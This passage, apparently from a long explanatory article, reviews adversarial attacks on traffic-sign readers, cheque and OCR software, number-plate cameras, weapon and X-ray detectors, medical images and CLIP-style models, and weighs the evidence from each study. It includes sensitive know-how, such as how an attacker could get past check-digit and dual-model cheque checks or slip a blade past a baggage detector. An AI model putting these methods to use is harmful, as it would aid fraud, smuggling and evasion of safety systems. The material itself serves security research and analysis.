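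If an attack works 50% of the time in each of the five stretches, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and appearing 96.9%. The gap is even larger with two stretches if the attack always fails in one and always works in the other. The average rate is again 50%, but a hiding attack never succeeds and an appearing attack always does. At equal rates, hiding can never succeed more often than appearing, because an attack that works in every stretch has also worked in at least one.

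Researchers usually measure success over fixed ranges, such as every five metres, which won't match the stretches exactly. With n ranges of equal length, the general formula raises each measured rate f_i to the power m/n before multiplying:

SysHA = ∏ f_i^(d/(nvt)) and SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − f_i)^(d/(nvt))

The speed v appears in the exponent, so we can estimate how much the slow driving on the rooftop mattered. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 50 metres and needs one second to store it, and a hiding attack succeeds 80% of the time in each one-second stretch. At 30 mph there are 3.7 stretches, and the attack succeeds in 44% of passes. At 5 mph there are 22, and it succeeds in fewer than 1%.

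The formulas treat the stretches as independent, which is probably their weakest assumption. A pattern may work along the whole approach if it suits the camera and the day's light, and fail along the whole approach if it doesn't. Hiding would then be easier than the formulas imply, and appearing would be harder. The rooftop results fit this better than they fit independence, since every combination either always worked or never did.

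### The earlier attacks, scored again

Wang and colleagues used the formulas to re-score the three hiding attacks. In these tests the attacker knew the detector. The researchers filmed printed signs outdoors from up to 30 metres away, then averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 seconds to one second.

| Attack | Average success per frame | Success with spatial memorization |
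|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Poor performance at one range of distances is enough to make a hiding attack fail. RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and FTE succeeded in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. SIB hid the sign in at least 56.6% of frames at every range, which explains why it kept about half of its score.

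The new scores depend heavily on the storage time, which nobody outside the car makers knows precisely. According to the formula, RP2 would succeed in about 15% of passes at 30 mph if the car took a second to store a sign, and in 2% if it took half a second. The tests with real cars put the storage time at no more than a second.

The scores also count a detection at any distance as a failure of the attack. That is reasonable if the car only has to show the sign to a driver. But the simulation showed that at 30 mph, a detection 8 metres from the line is too late for a car that has to brake by itself. At that speed, with a storage time of half a second, SIB scores about 50% over the full 30 metres, but 99% if only the distances beyond the 15-metre braking point count. The formula for hiding may therefore understate the danger to a self-driving car.

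To represent an attacker who has to rely on transfer, the researchers averaged each hiding attack's success rate over six other detectors. Together, the three attacks succeeded in 39.1% of frames but only 12.6% of passes, which is closer to the 6.67% on real cars.

Appearing attacks look more successful when the calculation takes memory into account. SIB's appearing attack then scored 87.6% when the attacker knew the detector and 64.2% when the pattern had to transfer to an unknown one, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for SIB's hiding attack. The hiding attack was about three times as successful as the appearing one when counted frame by frame with a known detector. Some refinements also add little once memory is included. SIB's nesting of one pattern inside another raised the per-frame success of an RP2 appearing attack by 22 percentage points, but the score with memory rose only from 98.2%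 to 100%.

These calculations did not involve a car. The researchers tested only hiding attacks in the rooftop experiment, so the 6.67% does not measure how often a car would display a false sign chosen by the attacker.

The effects of altering attacks are harder to predict. If a car reads the same sign as "30" at one distance and "80" at another, the outcome depends on which label it keeps. A car that keeps its first reading is vulnerable to a pattern that works from far away, while a car that updates its reading is vulnerable to one that works just before the car passes the sign. With a stop sign, the driver might see the right and wrong signs alternately or both at once. Wang and colleagues left these questions to later work.

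### A speed limit of 85

Other groups have altered speed-limit signs for real cars, usually for a single model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) used printed signs with patterns designed to be less noticeable to people, created without access to the car's model. It reports that the signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving, and claims this was the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier.

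The best-known test followed in February 2020, when the security company McAfee published the results of 18 months of research. Its researchers began with stickers that made their own webcam classifier misread a 35 mph sign as 45. A 2016 Tesla Model X then read the sign with similar stickers as 85 mph. The researchers removed stickers one by one and found that a single short piece of black tape on the "3" was enough to cause the 85 mph reading.

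The cars, a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X, had Tesla's first generation of driver-assistance hardware, which used a camera system and EyeQ3 chip from Mobileye. Tesla's cruise control could take its set speed from the sign reader. After the car misread the sign, the driver double-tapped the lever to turn on cruise control, and the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The driver braked well before it reached that speed.

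This is one of the few tests in which a wrong label demonstrably changed a car's speed. For that to happen, the sign reader had to make the error, the car had to have a function that used the label, and the driver had to switch that function on in a particular way at the right time. McAfee called the work "highly academic" as a threat and said the effect seemed to occur only when the driver first engaged the cruise control.

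McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the autumn of 2019. Both thanked the researchers, but neither announced plans to fix the existing system. Mobileye said that its newer cameras handled such cases, and a 2020 car with the latest version read the altered sign correctly in what McAfee describes as very limited testing. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and its newest cars at the time did not appear to read speed signs at all. As Beene reported in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (2020), Tesla did not answer questions about the research. Mobileye objected that the same change could fool human drivers, and said it had built the system to assist a driver, not to drive the car.

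Mobileye's first objection has some merit. Tape on a "3" can make it look more like an "8" to people as well as to cameras. McAfee says that many people who saw the sign didn't realise that anyone had changed it, but that doesn't mean they read it as 35. A driver who glanced at it might have made the same mistake as the camera. But the driver would also have known that 85 mph was absurd on that road, while the car evidently did not reject the reading as implausible.

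### Signs that appear for half a second

Also in 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, in *Phantom of the ADAS*, used flat images of objects to attack two driver-assistance systems. One was in a Tesla Model X, with Tesla's second- and third-generation hardware (HW 2.5 and HW 3). The other was the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver.

In one experiment, researchers inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard. The sign appeared in a corner of the screen for about half a second, and a Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. In another experiment, they projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road, and the Tesla braked. A Mobileye unit displayed false notifications in response to projected road signs, but the unit doesn't control the car, so a false sign could only mislead the driver.

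These images needed no calculated pattern. The detector correctly identified the pictured stop sign, but the car wrongly treated it as a real sign that applied to the road. This failure occurs at a later stage than the errors that RP2 or SIB cause, though the difference hardly matters for people in the car behind. The half-second exposure is also consistent with spatial memorization, in which one short detection is enough, although Nassi and colleagues' test did not examine how the Tesla stored signs.

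### How far the tests on single makes go

Jia and Lu's FTE attack shows the risk of relying on tests of one car. It fooled a commercial car, but their paper does not identify the car model. They also made only one attempt per attack, as they confirmed to Wang and colleagues. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt FTE, their version hid the sign from an academic detector in 98.7% of frames, compared with 98.8% for the original, but it failed in all 30 runs on four cars. The first car may have used a detector similar to the one on which Jia and Lu made the pattern.

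The single-make results also go out of date quickly. McAfee's sign worked on hardware from 2016 and failed on a car from 2020. The Teslas that stopped for phantom signs ran two generations of a system that Tesla has since replaced. The rooftop cars date from 2023 and 2024, and a maker can change a car's sign reader through a software update without disclosing it. A successful test shows that the attack worked on that car with that software. If the attack fails on a newer car, the maker may have fixed the flaw or may simply have used a different detector.

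### Tests on research vehicles

Small research vehicles allow experiments that would be dangerous on a road. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used two, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, and took their measurements on the Yahboom. The vehicles followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network took each camera image as input and output the point the vehicle should steer towards.

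The researchers ran each attack ten times, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds of attack in each run. In the attack most similar to a forged sign, a projector cast false lane lines onto the floor. The steering shifted by an average of 0.27 from its normal value, compared with 0.72 when an attacker overwrote the steering commands directly. The false lines did not slow the computer down, so a monitor that checked only for unusual processing loads would have missed the attack.

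Projected gradient descent, the method that Gao and colleagues used against sign classifiers, shifted the steering by 0.42. But here the attacker had already broken into the vehicle's software and altered the pictures after the camera took them, changing each pixel by up to nearly a quarter of the brightness range. Computing these changes on the vehicle also cut the frame rate by 68.5%, and the delay may have caused some of the steering error.

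Nguyen and colleagues did not test road signs, and their vehicles were in one respect easier to attack than a car, because the network's output controlled the steering directly. There was no tracker requiring several matching frames and no second sensor to check the camera against. A false line projected on the floor could therefore turn the wheels almost as soon as the projector came on.

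## What follows when a machine misreads digits?

Banks and post offices used machines to read handwritten numbers long before cars could read road signs. A sorting machine can route a letter by its postcode, and a bank needs the amount on a cheque before it can move the money, so a program that reads digits reliably saves a lot of clerical work. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) describe a cheque reader that US banks began using in June 1996. They report that it read millions of cheques per day in one passage and millions per month in another.

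The program first looks for places on the cheque that might contain the amount in figures. This can be difficult on a business cheque, where a date or a cheque number can look like an amount. It then cuts the ink into pieces, and a neural network called LeNet-5 scores each piece as one of 95 printable characters or as rubbish. The program discards every string that is not a well-formed amount and picks the best-scoring one left. Finally, it estimates how likely that answer is to be right and sends the cheque to a human operator if the estimate is too low.

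On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the cheque reader read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected the other 17%. Its predecessor had the same error rate but rejected 31%. According to LeCun and colleagues, banks considered a reader economically viable once it read half of all cheques with less than 1% error, so they expected people to process many of the cheques. A classifier in a typical MNIST experiment can't reject an image and has to label every one.

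### Why the place of the digit matters

A 3 that a machine reads as an 8 turns 300 into 800 and 3,000 into 8,000. In general, one wrong digit changes an amount by

(digit read − true digit) × 10^k

where k is the number of places to the left of the units. On a cheque for 3,333.33, the same misreading adds 5,000 in the first position and 0.05 in the last. A test on MNIST counts both as one error on one image. It also scores digits singly, while an amount is right only if every digit is right. At 99% accuracy per digit, a reader would get a six-digit amount entirely right about 94% of the time, if the errors were independent.

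The size of an error in a meter reading also depends on the misread digit's place. A utility bills the difference between two readings, so if a machine reads a 3 as an 8 in the thousands place, it bills the customer for 5,000 units too many. At the next correct reading, the meter appears to have run backwards, so the error is easy to spot, though the customer may already have paid.

A wrong digit anywhere in an account number or number plate identifies a different account or car, so the numerical size of the error doesn't matter. In a US ZIP code, the position of the error matters because the first digit stands for a group of states and the last two for a local area. An error in the first digit can send a letter across the country, while one in the last two may send it only to the next town.

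### Checks that catch a wrong digit

A cheque states its amount twice, in figures and in words. The 1998 reader used only the figures. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) describes later software that reads both with separate models and flags the cheque if the amounts differ or either model has low confidence. This is a strong safeguard against ordinary mistakes. If each model independently misread one cheque in 100 and picked one of nine equally likely wrong amounts, both would give the same wrong amount on only one cheque in 90,000. An attacker can undermine that independence by steering both models towards the same wrong amount.

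Account and routing numbers often include a check digit, an extra digit calculated from the others. To check the nine-digit routing number of a US bank, a program multiplies the digits by 3, 7, 1, 3, 7, 1, 3, 7 and 1 and adds up the results. The total must be a multiple of 10. If the reader mistakes a 3 for an 8, the total rises by 15, 35 or 5, depending on the position, and the check fails. (Multiplying by 2 would miss this very error, because the total would rise by 10.)

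The routing check catches every error in a single digit, but two errors can cancel out. Of the 81 ways to change two given digits, nine pass, so an attacker who can force two misreadings but can't choose the wrong labels would get past the check about one time in nine. An attacker who can choose both labels can pick a pair that passes. Amounts of money and most number plates have no check digit.

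Confidence thresholds work best against smudges and bad handwriting, which tend to lower a model's confidence. They offer less protection against an attacker who keeps changing the image until the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Human review works much better against such attacks, because a person who looks at the altered cheque still sees the true amount. But a cheque that passes the automatic checks may never reach a person.

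### Attacking a black-and-white cheque

Many optical character recognition (OCR) programs, which read text from pictures, first convert the picture to pure black and white. This removes most of the attacks described so far. For example, the attack on MetaMind's digit reader changed each pixel by 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A black pixel becomes 0.3 and a white pixel becomes 0.7, and rounding restores both to their original values.

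An attacker must therefore flip pixels completely, and a lone black dot on white paper is easy to see. Balkanski and colleagues' method, SCAR, flips one pixel at a time to find the flips that most reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. It tests only pixels at the edge of the ink, where a flip looks like a slightly ragged pen stroke. SCAR needs the model's confidence scores but not its weights, so it would not work on a model that returns only a label.

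The researchers tried their attacks on several readers, including these three:

| Reader | Images attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on black-and-white MNIST | 100 digits | 80% misread after at most 7 of 784 pixels flipped |
| Tesseract, an open-source OCR program | 100 printed four-letter words | About half read as another English word after one pixel flipped |
| Commercial cheque software | 111 cheques | 19 (17.1%) read as the same wrong amount in figures and words |

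The MNIST figure comes from a simpler version of SCAR that can flip pixels anywhere, but the full version needed only slightly more flips. When allowed more flips, both versions fooled the network on nearly every digit. The drop to 17.1% on cheques is therefore large, and much of it is probably due to having to fool two models at once.

For the cheques, the researchers licensed software from companies that supply most of the major US banks. Their attack first lowered both models' confidence in the true amount, then chose the wrong amount to which both gave the highest probability and pushed both towards it. Both models read one $401 cheque as $701, each with at least 80% confidence. The attacker has limited control over the amount, because both models must already give it some probability.

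In about three-quarters of the successful attacks, both models gave the wrong amount at least 50% confidence. A bank that rejected everything below that level would still have accepted about 13% of the 111 cheques. These high-confidence attacks flipped an average of only 27 pixels per cheque, on images 1,000 pixels wide.

The researchers tested working commercial software, but not a bank's live service. They altered image files instead of paper cheques, and deposited none of them. They argue that a fraudster could submit such a file to a banking app in place of a photograph. The high-confidence attacks took about 10,400 queries per cheque, and each query returned scores. Someone with a licensed copy of the software may be able to do this, but a bank would probably notice a customer who submitted the same cheque thousands of times.

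Balkanski and colleagues also prove that some simple classifiers of black-and-white images can withstand many flipped pixels. For ten classes and images the size of an MNIST digit, the proof guarantees that each class has at least one image that keeps its label after any change to about a fifth of its pixels. That image need not look like a digit, so the proof gives a bank little assurance that its classifier will read altered digits correctly.

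### Changed words and numbers in documents

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, attacked an earlier version of Tesseract with full knowledge of its model. Tesseract reads a whole line of text at once, so the attack had to make it output an exact string of characters. They rendered 120 words in 16 font styles and tried to make the program read each word as its opposite, such as "hire" as "fire". They succeeded with 79% to 97% of the words, depending on the font.

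Song and Shmatikov also altered images of whole emails. In one, Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21" and a visit of "5 minutes" as "50 minutes". They point out that language software is unlikely to catch such changes, because a wrong date or number fits the text as well as the right one. They chose a new weekday that matched the new date, so a calendar check would also have missed the error.

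A wrong word can also cause errors in the next program that uses the text. Song and Shmatikov altered the images of 250 news documents, which Tesseract then read and other software sorted by topic. The sorting software put 86.3% of the resulting texts under the topic Song and Shmatikov had chosen. An attacker has more freedom in such a system because the altered text doesn't need to convince a person.

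The attack had serious limits. It did not work on the older version of Tesseract or on two other OCR programs, one of which converts images to black and white and so removed almost all of the perturbation. An altered word also stopped fooling Tesseract when the researchers pasted it into a different document, because Tesseract's reading of a word depends on the words around it. The changes had to be much larger to survive printing and scanning, and Tesseract rejected most of those images as too noisy. In one printed example that survived, "superiority" became "inferiority".

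Two years later, Balkanski and colleagues removed some of these limits. They attacked a newer version of Tesseract without access to its weights, and their pixel flips were already black and white, so rounding could not erase them. But they worked with image files, and both papers left the attack on paper documents largely unsolved. Both papers also tested software that is now at least six years old, so their success rates are weak evidence of how current document readers would perform.

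### When a camera misreads a number plate

Police in the United States use cameras that read number plates and compare them with lists of wanted vehicles. Flock Safety, a large supplier, says it works with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies. Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026) reports that police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 alerts for stolen cars and felonies from 2023 and 2024 and found that the camera had misread the plate in 71% of them.

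Stolen cars are rare, so even a fairly accurate reader can produce mostly false alerts, and the 71% figure is not the share of all plates that the cameras misread. In an invented example, a million cars pass, 100 of them stolen, and the cameras misread 2% of plates. If one misread plate in 100 matches a plate on the list, there are about 200 false alerts and 98 real ones, so two-thirds of the alerts are false.

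Flock says that its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly under optimal conditions. At 96%, they would read only about 75% of seven-character plates entirely correctly if errors are independent. The actual share is probably higher, because a blurred picture tends to spoil several characters at once. Flock also says that Roseville used older cameras, mounted them higher and further away than the company recommends, and photographed only the rear of vehicles.

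One Roseville driver triggered false alerts at least six times because the camera read a 9 on his plate as an 8. He agreed to remove a plate cover that officials thought might be the cause, but the alerts continued. Officers there must verify an alert before acting on it, and the department knows of no wrongful stop or arrest from the errors.

In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, acting on a false match, surrounded Joel Feder's car with four police vehicles and patted him down, according to CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen*. The main error was human. Someone in California had reported a plate stolen, and the national database listed it as "34 DTM", without the small "10" in the middle. Checking the alert against that database could not have revealed the mistake.

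Human review can also fail when the records are right. If Focal News' *Gunnison police stop mother and teens at gunpoint* (2026) is accurate, an officer in Colorado stopped a family at gunpoint after a camera misread their plate, although the dispatcher had twice said the car was not stolen. With an automatic fine there may be no stop, and the person wrongly fined has to notice the error and contest it, ideally with a photograph showing a different car.

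None of these cases involved an attacker. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) tested whether a printed pattern around a plate could force errors in fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader. They photographed one car from many distances and angles, in sunlight, at dusk and at night. A pattern meant to cause any error reduced correct readings by 49.2% compared with the bare plate. A pattern meant to produce a specific false reading, two characters different from the real plate, succeeded in 13.8% of images.

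The pattern meant to cause any error reduced correct readings by 60% in full sunlight but increased them by 35% with a camera flash at night. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the pattern helped the program find the plate, whose reflective surface was then easy to read.

The researchers had full access to the plate reader's weights and designed the patterns for a single plate on a single car. They chose not to test the patterns on commercial systems, so the results do not show that they would fool a police camera. A driver who wants to avoid tolls would also have to cause a misreading at every camera, whereas a single misreading could be enough to get the owner of the wrongly reported plate fined or stopped.

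## What follows when a machine mislabels an object?

A plate reader reports a number, and the car is treated as suspicious only if that number is on a list. A weapon detector or baggage scanner classifies the threat directly, so it can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. These errors rarely do equal harm, and they serve different attackers. A smuggler wants the scanner to miss a knife, while someone who wants a building evacuated needs the detector to report a weapon that isn't there.

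### A harmless thing labelled dangerous

The best-known forced error of this kind involves a model turtle that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed in colour for *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). They took 100 photographs of it from a wide range of viewpoints. Inception-v3, the classifier that mislabelled a microwave as a phone in the sticker tests, labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled an ordinary print of the same turtle correctly almost every time. The researchers designed the attack to produce the label "rifle", which they had picked at random from the classifier's labels.

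The turtle has an ordinary shape, and the attack lies entirely in its colours. Athalye and colleagues gave expectation over transformation its name and extended it from flat pictures to solid objects. This is harder, because a sign seen from the side is a squashed version of the same picture, while a turtle seen from behind is a different picture altogether. Their program looks for the colour pattern x' that maximises

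E_{t ∼ T} [ log P(y_t | t(x')) − λ ‖LAB(t(x')) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

Here x is the turtle's original colour pattern, and t draws the turtle in one random view, with its own distance, rotation, lighting and background. P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target label y_t for that view, and E averages over the range of views T. The second part penalises visible change, with weight λ. LAB codes colours so that the distance between two codes roughly matches how different the colours look to people.

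Each pixel in a rendered view is a weighted sum of pixels from the colour pattern, plus a constant for the background. The program can therefore calculate how changing one spot on the shell would affect the classifier's output for that view, and it adjusts the pattern over many batches of views. For the printed objects, the researchers also simulated camera noise and the printer's colour errors.

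They printed only two objects. The other was a baseball, which the classifier labelled "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs and correctly in ten. A larger test used ten digital models, including a dog, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 random target labels for each. Over 100 simulated views of each of the 200 resulting models, the classifier gave the target label 83.4% of the time on average. The standard deviation was 21.7 percentage points, so some combinations of object and label worked much worse than others.

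The experiment was white-box, meaning the attacker had full access to the classifier, which had to assign one of 1,000 ImageNet labels to each picture. It shows that a solid object can keep a wrong label of the attacker's choice as a camera moves around it, which was in doubt in 2017. It doesn't show that a security system would report the turtle as a gun. The classifier wasn't connected to an alarm, and a guard looking at the camera picture would see a turtle.

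### A crisp packet at Kenwood High School

In October 2025, a false "gun" label brought armed police to a school in Baltimore County, Maryland. The system had made an ordinary mistake, not one caused by an attack. The case is useful because the people involved left a record of how they handled the label.

Taki Allen, 16, was eating crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice and put the empty packet in his pocket. Minutes later, he told The Baltimore Banner, several police officers arrived, pointed guns at him (his grandfather counted eight) and ordered him to the ground. They handcuffed him, searched him and found the packet.

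The alert came from Omnilert, a weapon-detection program that the county's schools introduced in 2023. It searches pictures from about 7,000 school cameras for people and objects near them. Omnilert said its monitoring staff checked the picture first. Company spokesperson Blake Mitchell said the picture closely resembled a gun being held, so the staff verified it and forwarded it to the school system's safety team within seconds.

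The school system and the county police later issued a joint statement with a timeline, which East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun* reprinted. The alert went out for review at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a county police safety facilitator had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

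One group of reviewers confirmed the error, and a second group corrected it within about two minutes. The correction made no difference, because the alert had also gone to the principal. Under the county's rules, principals receive alerts and cancellations only for information, and the central safety office decides whether to call the police. A spokesperson for the school system first said the principal did not know about the cancellation and had followed protocol. She later clarified that principals are expected to deal with the central office directly.

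The report also became more definite as it passed from person to person. The original alert was for an object in a picture that looked enough like a firearm to trigger it, but the report that reached the police was of a person with a weapon. The third of the four terms multiplied in the earlier formula for expected harm is the chance that nobody corrects the error. The Kenwood case suggests that a correction should count only if it reaches whoever is about to act.

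Mitchell blamed the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way Allen held it, and said that most people would still take it for a gun. Allen, who says the police showed him the picture, said it looked like a bag of crisps. Omnilert has not released the picture, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge who is right. The disagreement affects how far human review can be expected to stop forced labels. A reviewer will probably catch a picture that fools only the model, like those of the turtle, but one that also looks like a gun to the reviewer will get through. Making such a picture requires no knowledge of machine learning.

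With 7,000 cameras, some review is unavoidable. If each camera caused one false alert every ten years (an invented rate), the county would still get 700 a year, or about two a day. In Charles County, also in Maryland, Omnilert alerts go only to the security team, which usually sends the principal a picture and asks who the student is. Jason Stoddard, who runs that team, said the district had not had a false positive. He was describing his own team's work in a smaller district, but sending alerts to fewer people would have removed the route by which the Kenwood alert reached the police.

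Both the company and the school system said the technology had worked as intended. But county officials called for a review of how the school uses it, according to Tsui and Sottile in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun by school's AI security system*. Weeks later, another alert led police to move students and search a second school, Parkville, where they found no threat, according to *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun shuts down another school*.

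A false match from a roadside camera can have the same result. Casey (2026), in *Flock Safety Is Under Fire, but It's Only a Part of Modern Mass Surveillance*, reports that the Institute for Justice, a US law firm that brings civil-liberties cases, analysed 24 traffic stops linked to plate-reader errors and found that officers had pointed guns at innocent people in two-thirds of them. The rate for all mistaken stops is probably lower, since lawyers are less likely to hear about a stop that ends in an apology. In these 24 cases, as at Kenwood, the machine supplied only the label, and an armed officer acted on it.

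### A dangerous thing labelled harmless

At an airport or a railway station, the person who wants the wrong label is a traveller carrying something forbidden. Software that detects knives and guns in X-ray pictures of luggage helps the inspectors there. The traveller can't attack it with a printed pattern, because an X-ray picture shows little of an object's surface. It depends on how much of the beam gets through:

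I = I₀ · exp(−μx)

I₀ is the strength of the beam before it meets the object, I is its strength afterwards, x is the object's thickness, and μ depends on the material. Ink is too thin to weaken the beam much, so Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *X-Adv*, altered shapes instead of colours. They used a computer simulation of the scanner to design small metal objects, printed them and packed them near a blade without covering it.

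The traveller has to rely on transfer, as does the owner of a car with a closed sign reader, because no inspector will let someone scan the same bag repeatedly to see what works. The researchers designed the objects on one detector and tested them on others they had trained separately. They packed boxes with belongings borrowed from staff and students and made 80 scans on a commercial machine of a type common at stations and airports.

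The table shows results for two detectors: DOAM, which is designed for X-ray pictures, and Faster R-CNN. The score is mean average precision, which combines how many of the forbidden items a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. A perfect detector scores 100.

| Metal objects in the box | DOAM | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.35 | 95.35 |
| In the positions the attack chose | 33.16 | 24.67 |
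| Slightly shifted and turned | 50.97 | 57.38 |
| In random positions | 76.17 | 75.57 |

The attack lost much of its effect when the objects moved, as they do in a suitcase on its way to a scanner. The effect also varied by item. With the objects in their best positions, DOAM's score fell by 18 points for one kind of blade and by 80 for another. In a larger set of 210 packed boxes, the same detector's score fell from 91.74 to 27.50 at the strongest of four attack levels.

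These objects were made to cause any wrong label, and a detector that calls a folding knife a pair of scissors loses points but still raises an alarm, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of the blades went unnoticed. In a separate test on image files, the researchers compared this attack with a targeted version meant to make the detector treat the item as background, which is what a smuggler needs. The detector missed 1,632 items under the targeted attack and 1,274 under the untargeted one. But it scored 38.82 under the targeted attack and only 23.05 under the untargeted one, because the untargeted attack also caused many false detections. A buyer who compared detectors by the usual score would therefore underrate the more dangerous attack.

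Liu and colleagues write in their introduction that they successfully attacked a commercial X-ray inspection system, but only the scanner was commercial. The maker keeps its detection software secret and the researchers couldn't use it, so they ran the scans through their own detectors. They told two suppliers of inspection systems and an airport user about the results. It is still unknown how the commercial software would have performed. The same was true of sign readers until someone drove real cars past altered signs.

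A human inspector looks at the X-ray image before anyone acts on this label, and the blade is still visible in it. The researchers write that a smuggler would find it hard to get past human inspectors, and they urged the airport to keep employing them. If an airport used the software to decide which bags inspectors look at, that protection would shrink, and the other passengers would bear the risk.

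### A car that a roadside camera did not log

For a camera network that searches for stolen and wanted vehicles, missing a car is the same kind of error as missing a knife. Flock Safety, whose plate readers were involved in the false matches above, says it has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 US states, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network*. Besides plates, the cameras record a car's make, colour, damage and stickers, so a driver can't escape them just by making the plate hard to read.

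In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris covered in a computer-generated pattern past a Flock camera at Def Con, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell It Was A Car* reported, citing Swearingen, that the camera filmed the Yaris but its software did not classify it as a car. This hiding attack is stronger than altering the plate, because a car the software doesn't detect leaves no record for the police to search.

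The evidence was thin. There was a single public test, and Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, a Czech news report, noted that nobody had published the camera's raw logs, a full video or an independent check. Swearingen had also tried his patterns on 11 detection models in some 31 million tests. Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*, repeated his claim to have beaten them all. Centrum.cz adds that, by the project's own admission, no single pattern reliably fools all 11. These statements can both be true if different patterns beat different models, but a car can display only one pattern at a time.

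A fuller account in September weakened the claim. Carscoops (2026) described tests that the video producers Donut Media ran with Swearingen's project, again on a Yaris. Without a wrap, the camera's software detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen said that it saves no picture below 75%, so the pattern had to lower the confidence below that threshold. With the pattern over the whole body, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The team had to cover the windows too before the camera failed to trigger.

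That version is of little use on a road, because the driver can't see out of the side windows. Carscoops mentions no test with a plain covering over the same windows, so it is unclear how much of the final result came from the pattern rather than from hiding a part of the car that the software relies on. By September, one camera had missed the car in one configuration after detecting the same pattern in another, a narrower result than the early headlines' claim that the cameras could not recognise the car.

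Neither Carscoops nor Cluley quotes a reply from Flock to these tests. Flock Safety (2025) responded at length to a security researcher's findings about its devices and software, but that was before the conference. The safeguards it announced in 2026 mainly concern who may search the data and how long police keep it, with a recommended limit of seven days instead of 30. They wouldn't affect whether a camera detects a patterned car.

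Swearingen told reporters that he had wanted to attend a protest without being tracked, and he regards the patterns as a way to opt out. A car thief who uses one harms the owner of the stolen car, but when the driver is someone nobody is looking for, it is hard to name a victim, except other road users if the windows are covered. A person watching the video would still easily see the car, because the pattern is very conspicuous. But police normally search the records that the software creates, so a person is unlikely to look at a car that has no record.

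### Medical images

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), a policy article in Science, that attackers in medicine may be insiders with money at stake, unlike the outsiders in the cases so far. Health insurers increasingly use software to help decide which diagnoses and procedures to pay for. A clinic that wanted approval for an operation could alter the picture of a harmless mole so that the insurer's model labelled it cancerous. The insurer would lose money, and the patient might undergo unnecessary surgery.

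The clinic sends an image file, so it avoids most of the difficulties that weaken attacks on road signs and luggage. The doctor would normally catch a wrong label, but in this case the doctor may want the label to be wrong.

Later work has tested whether other doctors would notice. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used an image generator to alter mammograms, the X-ray pictures used to look for breast cancer. A diagnosis model then misread 69.1% of the images it had originally read correctly. Five breast radiologists looked for the altered images, and the best spotted 71% and the worst 29%. The changes affected the tissue that a diagnosis depends on, so they were closer to forged evidence than to the faint noise of the first digital attacks. A specialist reviewing the file would therefore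 be a weaker safeguard than a guard looking at a misclassified turtle. The study was an experiment and the 2019 article an argument about incentives, and neither documents a clinic that has committed this fraud.

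## What changes when the model can read words?

Some newer image models can read the letters on a stop sign, so their answers can depend on what the word means, whereas a conventional classifier treats the letters as a pattern of pixels. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied one such model, OpenAI's CLIP, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* and showed that a written label can outweigh the appearance of the object it is attached to. According to the technology news site The Decoder, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod, and a dog as a pizza when the word "pizza" was in the picture.

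Researchers call this a typographic attack. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* points out that it needs only pen and paper. The turtle that a classifier took for a rifle needed a colour pattern calculated over many views. Models other than CLIP have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark called SCAM, which tested 99 vision-language models on pictures with misleading written labels. Their accuracy fell by 26% on average.

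### Why training on captions teaches a model to read

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image x into a list of numbers v(x), and the other turns a phrase k into a list t(k). OpenAI trained them together on pictures with captions, so that the two lists point in nearly the same direction when a picture and a caption belong together. To label a picture, the user supplies some candidate phrases and the program picks the closest:

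label = argmax_k cos(v(x), t(k))

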